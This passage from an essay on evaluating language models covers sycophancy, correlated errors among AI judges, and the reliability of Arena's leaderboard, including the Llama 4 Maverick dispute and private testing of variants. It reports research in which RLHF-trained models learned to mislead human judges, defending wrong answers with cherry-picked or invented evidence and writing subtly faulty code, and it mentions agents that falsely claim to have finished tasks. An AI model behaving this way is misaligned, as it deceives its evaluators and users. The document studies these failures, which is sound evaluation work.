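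Flattery is harder to deal with because the user is often the judge. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer chatbot replies that matched the user's stated views, even after adjusting for many other qualities. They also asked people and an automated judge to compare correct replies to common misconceptions with well-written replies that agreed with the misconception. Both usually preferred the correct reply but sometimes chose the flattering one, especially when the misconception was difficult to refute.

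This becomes more serious when developers train models on such verdicts. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used human-style feedback to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. They approved more answers after the training, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The models had become better at defending wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and at writing programs whose faults were hard to find.

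The researchers could detect this only because both tasks had answer keys. If the same training had made essays on animal experiments more persuasive but no better, the win rate would have risen and nobody would have had a correct answer to check it against. This is a strong reason to be suspicious when a model improves quickly on a comparison that its developer also used for training.

The time limit makes the result less general, since experts with a full day might have caught many of the errors. But judges in real studies, such as the law professors, are often just as hurried. More time, search tools and a written critique of each answer should all help, but would make each verdict more expensive. Evaluators could also rewrite every answer in the same neutral tone, but this would remove confidence even where the argument justified it. It seems better to plant a known mistake in some answers,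 write a confident and a hesitant version of each, and measure how much more often judges miss the mistake in the confident version.

Automated judges have similar weaknesses, and people can deliberately game them with answers that have no merit.

### When the judges share a bias

If all the members of a panel favour longer answers, a unanimous verdict may mean only that one answer was longer.

To measure dependence between judges, researchers usually start with questions that have correct answers. They record a 1 whenever a judge is wrong and a 0 whenever it is right, then correlate these records for every pair of judges. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

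n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The estimate of about two votes in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* comes from an average correlation of 0.391 on the main dataset, since 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) is about 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Even when they unanimously gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The paper estimates that panels of people contain roughly twice as much independent information.

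The problem was just as bad for pairwise comparison. On 1,000 pairs in which one answer was known to be better, the panel was worth 2.0 votes and was correct 92.7% of the time, while its best member alone was correct 95.5% of the time. But nobody can reliably identify the best member without an answer key, so a panel may still be the safer choice. In a test on the main dataset, asking judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy.

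Choosing judges from different companies helps less than we might expect. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, although it outperformed each of its members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the three most strongly correlated pairs of judges each paired models from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

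Some of this correlation arises simply because any two judges tend to fail on the same hard questions. Kuai and colleagues therefore account for difficulty before looking for dependence. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of the questions at a certain level of difficulty. If their errors are otherwise independent, both should fail on about 1%. If both fail on 6%, the extra 5 percentage points are evidence of a shared weakness. They give more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising, and separately measure how often two models choose the same wrong option.

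Both measures predicted mistakes in judging. The more a judge's errors overlapped with another model's, the more the judge tended to approve that model's wrong answers (rank correlations of about 0.5). But correcting for the overlap helped little by itself. Giving more weight to the judges that had been more accurate before accounted for 3.4 points of the panel's 3.5-point gain over a majority vote.

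For questions without an answer key, there are no errors to correlate. One option is to treat the majority verdict of a human panel as correct and count each departure from it as an error. This would miss any bias that automated judges share with people, who also seem to favour longer, more confident and more flattering answers. A judge that has learned these biases from human preferences will agree with people more often because of them, so a high agreement rate can't rule them out.

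The editing experiments offer a way around this. An evaluator can pad some answers, have an expert confirm that the padding adds nothing, and ask the whole panel to compare each padded copy with its original. If most judges prefer the padded copies, they share a length bias, and adding another judge of the same kind won't remove it.

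## Evidence from public voting platforms

The largest panel of human judges is on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a website where anyone can vote. Millions of votes can measure its visitors' preferences very precisely, but not how well those preferences match the quality of the answers.

### From a visitor's prompt to a ranking

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena then reveals the names and picks new models for the next round. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes count only if visitors cast them before seeing the names. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes.

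Arena filters votes before using them. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), one filter limits how often the most common prompts can count, which removes about 10% of votes. Another removes conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering (under 4%), and a third removes people whose votes look arbitrary. Arena also gives less weight to models that appear very often.

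In 2026, Arena began turning some chats with a single model into comparisons partway through. Users voting in these comparisons tended to favour the answer on the left, which adds to the limited evidence of position bias in people. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both biases by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model.

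As of 22 November, Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for text alone, compared with 2,918 comparisons by 16 professors in the contracts study. Arena's prompts are mostly new, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training. The voters also wrote the prompts themselves, so they know what they wanted, unlike a physician who judges answers to a colleague's question.

People who ask a legal question usually don't know the answer, and nobody checks the winning reply for invented cases. Arena also doesn't know how much most voters know about the subjects they ask about. Each pair of answers normally gets a single vote, so there is no agreement rate to calculate, and the scores average over voters with opposite tastes. (The video board used to let several people vote on the same pair, but since March 2026 only the prompt's author can.) There is also no human baseline, so we can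 use a score of 1,527 to compare a model with other models, but not to judge whether a competent person would have written a better answer.

### How much do the rankings separate models?

Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena in late November with 1,527 points, 7 more than the next model. With that lead, it would be expected to beat the next model 51% of the time. The model in 15th place had 1,493 points, and the leader would beat it only about 55% of the time. Arena would need nearly 10,000 direct votes between the top two models to measure a 51% win rate with a margin of error of one percentage point.

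Some of the rankings on Arena's text board also don't match other evidence of ability. Claude Opus 5.5 was 5 points above Claude Fable 5.2, although Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects on the Remote Labor Index. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, was also a point above Fable 5.2. These results are compatible because Arena describes the text board as a test of everyday chat, and most everyday questions don't need a model that can finish a freelance project. People therefore shouldn't use the board as a general measure of ability.

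Users have noticed similar gaps. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, an engineer formerly at Tesla and OpenAI, became "a bit suspicious" when a Gemini model ranked far ahead of the rest but did worse when he used it. Claude 3.5, which he found among the best for his everyday work, ranked much lower. One person's experience is weak evidence, but Karpathy could check whether the answers worked.

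Arena has tried to make the rankings more informative by sorting prompts into categories. In November 2025, it introduced an Expert board, which uses only the most specific and deeply reasoned 5.5% of prompts. The older Hard category includes about a third of all prompts. Arena reports that the Expert prompts separate models more sharply, which fits the earlier finding that stronger models win more often on better prompts.

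Eight occupational leaderboards came out at the same time, including ones for law and government, medicine, and writing. Of those with a published vote count, the software board is by far the largest, with 3,086,586 votes, or a third of the total. Its top two models have 1,549 and 1,548 points (Arena, 2026).

| Model | Rank (score), all text | Rank (score), software |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 (1,527) | 1 (1,549) |
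| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 (1,520) | 2 (1,548) |
| Muse Wonder | 4 (1,512) | 3 (1,545) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 (1,507) | 9 (1,534) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 (1,501) | 5 (1,540) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Below 15 | 11 (1,531) |

Opus 5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 6 points overall and trails it by 6 on software. The change in rank reflects only small differences, since the leader's predicted win rate is under 51% in both cases.

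Scores in smaller categories are much less precise. On the French-language board in December 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) put the top model at 1,518 points, plus or minus 33, from 377 votes. Its true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 23rd.

The board names "Expert" and "Legal & Government" are also easy to misread, because they describe the prompts rather than the voters. A law student and a practising lawyer might type the same question, and the student might prefer a reply that the lawyer would reject. Trained and lay readers disagreed in the same way about AI fiction, so votes on expert-level prompts are a poor substitute for expert judgments.

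### Adjusting for style

Arena's founders worried early on that voters were rewarding presentation. LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site, added each answer's length and its number of headings, bold phrases and list items to the regression, as in the length adjustment described earlier. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet then tied for first with ChatGPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third. Some of the apparent differences between leading models had therefore come from length and formatting.

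The style correction doesn't work for every task. When LMArena launched a leaderboard for models that search the web, it found that style affected votes differently there and went back to an unadjusted ranking while it studied why. Adjusting for headings and bold text also doesn't correct for flattery or unjustified confidence. LMArena has worked on controlling for sentiment, but tone is harder to separate from quality than formatting is.

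### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. Users were puzzled because they didn't find it better than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news article on the dispute, gives a likely reason. Meta had apparently entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one available to users.

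Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version of Maverick was customised for human preference, and that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena released over 2,000 of the comparisons for people to inspect, added the public version of Maverick to the site and updated its policy.

In remarks that Willison also quotes, Meta said that leaderboards like Arena are often skewed towards uses that don't match what normal people do in its product. It said it had generally tried to build its models around the main uses of its own assistant instead. This is a reasonable criticism of Arena, but it is somewhat at odds with Meta's decision to enter a version customised to please voters.

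The public version of Maverick now ranks 260th on Arena, behind versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the first half of 2024. Arena's methods have changed since Maverick's release, so this rank isn't directly comparable with the experimental version's second place, but a model that really was second in April 2025 should rank above models that were nearly a year old by then. The experimental version may well have been more pleasant to talk to. The main problem was that people took its rank as information about the public version, which behaved differently.

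### Choosing the best of many scores

A few weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported an audit of Arena covering 2 million comparisons and 243 models. The researchers found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the main site before Llama 4's release, and another 16 on the image leaderboard, while Google had tested 10. These counts are approximate because the researchers identified the variants by asking anonymous models who had made them. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the audit because they thought Arena was showing one of Cohere's models too rarely.

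Private testing can raise a score even if every variant is equally good. Suppose a developer enters ten variants whose true score is 1,400, and each gets 1,000 votes. The standard error of each score is then about 11 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.54 standard errors above 1,400, or roughly 1,417. If the developer releases only that variant, its published score starts about 17 points too high. On the current leaderboard, 17 points would lift the model in 15th place to 5th.

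| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, 1,000 votes each | Excess after 9,000 fresh votes for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 27 | 22 | 2.2 |

Fresh votes shrink the excess because luck is as likely to lower them as to raise them. If they make up nine tenths of the total, only a tenth of the original excess remains on average.

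Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model that had both done well on internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can exploit this noise by publishing the higher score. With margins of about 20 points, choosing the higher-scoring of two identical copies would raise the published score by about 6 points on average.

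Arena had a better objection to the size of the claimed effect. Singh and colleagues had also run a simulation, and they report the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the variants are assumed to differ, and that the researchers had chosen this number arbitrarily. In Arena's own simulation, the gain from luck was around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple calculation above gives about 14 for the same case, so Arena's figure is believable.

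The two sides were partly measuring different things. Suppose the ten variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The top-scoring variant will then come out about 35 points above the average, and 27 of those points will reflect a real difference in how much voters like it. Fresh votes would remove only the other 8. Arena considers the real difference a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

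I think this is right only to the extent that votes track quality.

A developer that enters ten variants has ten times as many chances to find one that visitors like as a competitor that enters a single model. Visitors may like a variant for its flattery or length as well as for better reasoning.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere that year. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs, perhaps because the labs didn't know about the option or had fewer models to test.

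They asked Arena to publish every private result and to set a limit, such as three variants at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), does neither. Developers can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model before testing ends. But Arena now labels a score "preliminary" if it is based on votes from before the model's release, and keeps the label until enough new votes arrive. If a developer arranges early public access on Arena, the model it releases must be identical to the one tested.

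The label deals with luck if readers notice it. Discarding the earlier votes would remove the luck completely. This seems feasible, since in July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards using only votes from that month onwards. Publishing the number of variants tested would also help readers judge how much selection went into a score.

### Unequal access to data

Arena also gives developers conversations that they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together had received 8.9%. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of comparisons, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the startup Reka. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience.

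Arena also objected that open models made up 40.9% of its comparisons, not 8.8%. The figures differ mainly because Singh and colleagues put models with downloadable weights, such as Llama, in a separate group, which had 29.7% of the data. Adding the two groups gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

The data could be valuable because some prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. Their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, respectively. Scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU were slightly lower with Arena data, at 64.4% for the 30% mix and 65.9% for the 70% mix, compared with 66.5% without it.

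The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% gain. Arena objected that the result doesn't apply to its own rankings, because Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed prompts and an automated judge. The experiment does show that training on Arena-style prompts improves performance on similar prompts. It is weaker evidence of overfitting, because a multiple-choice test doesn't measure whether the model also became better at other conversations.

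Retired models are another difficulty. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired. The share of prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. A retired model's score therefore depends on the questions visitors used to ask, so a model that was good at Russian would get little credit for it. Arena now publishes a list of retired models, but neither a list nor reweighting can show how an old model would do on new prompts.

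### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how many votes they would have to remove to change the top-ranked model. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ranking. In an older public dataset of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap places at the top. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

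Both votes were upsets, in which one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. The Bradley–Terry model gives such results a lot of influence because it considers them so unlikely. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes, mostly from close comparisons. Removing one loss in a comparison that it had a 90% chance of winning raises its score by about

173.7 × 0.9 / (5,000 × 0.25) = 0.125 points

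Removing two such losses raises a model's score by a quarter of a point, which can change the order only if the models were already almost level. With 5,000 votes, the margin of error is about 10 points, so a lead that small was never reliable. A 7-point lead is much harder to overturn this way. If the second-place model had 20,000 votes, closing the gap would take over 200 such removals.

The result is a good reason to ignore tiny leads, but not to think that the whole ranking is arbitrary. Similarly, in professional basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team.

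The ranking from MT-Bench, where experts compared answers to 80 prepared questions, was much more robust. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and careful prompts explain the difference. That may be part of the reason, but MT-Bench had only six models, and its leader may have been further ahead. The researchers also found that neither human nor automated judges consistently produced more fragile rankings.

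Close scores also make a ranking easier to manipulate. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred dishonest votes, out of about 1.7 million, could significantly change the top positions. Careless votes can also distort a ranking. In another study they cite, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Platforms check for bots, limit how often people can vote, and remove suspicious voting patterns and conversations that reveal a model's identity. These defences make manipulation harder, but a few bad votes can still change a close ranking, so publishing ranges of ranks is safer than announcing a winner.

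### Paid evaluations and agents

Arena now sells detailed analysis of its users' judgements to businesses, including the AI developers whose models it ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, reports that Arena's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026, eight months after the service launched. This income depends on how much customers use the service, so it could fall quickly if they lost interest.

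This gives Arena a reason to keep large developers happy, but also a reason to protect its reputation, since nobody would pay for votes they thought were rigged. There is no evidence that paying improves a model's rank. The more likely problem comes from the service working as intended. Developers who know in detail what voters like can train models to provide it, and scores will then rise whether or not the answers get better. LMArena has called it "a positive thing" when testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. That may be true for casual chat, but it is harder to accept for medical or moral advice.

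Arena has started to use measures other than votes. In June 2026, it launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks, judging success from people's behaviour, such as whether they download the file, express disapproval or have to try again. In October, it added an Alignment Index, which covers failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. These measures make sense for agents because a visitor who glances at two finished programs can't easily tell which has a hidden fault.

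Measures of behaviour can be misleading too. Arena's first measure of how well models respond to correction counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that made none could not score at all. Arena changed the measure in September 2026. Two weeks later, it replaced its rules for detecting failed commands with an automated judge, because the rules had flagged some correct tests as failures and missed some real errors.

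These signals are also less useful for questions that don't end in a finished task. Someone who asks whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments has no file to download, and may ask a follow-up because the reply was bad or because it was interesting. Evaluators still need people to judge the arguments in such replies, though those people don't have to be Arena's voters.
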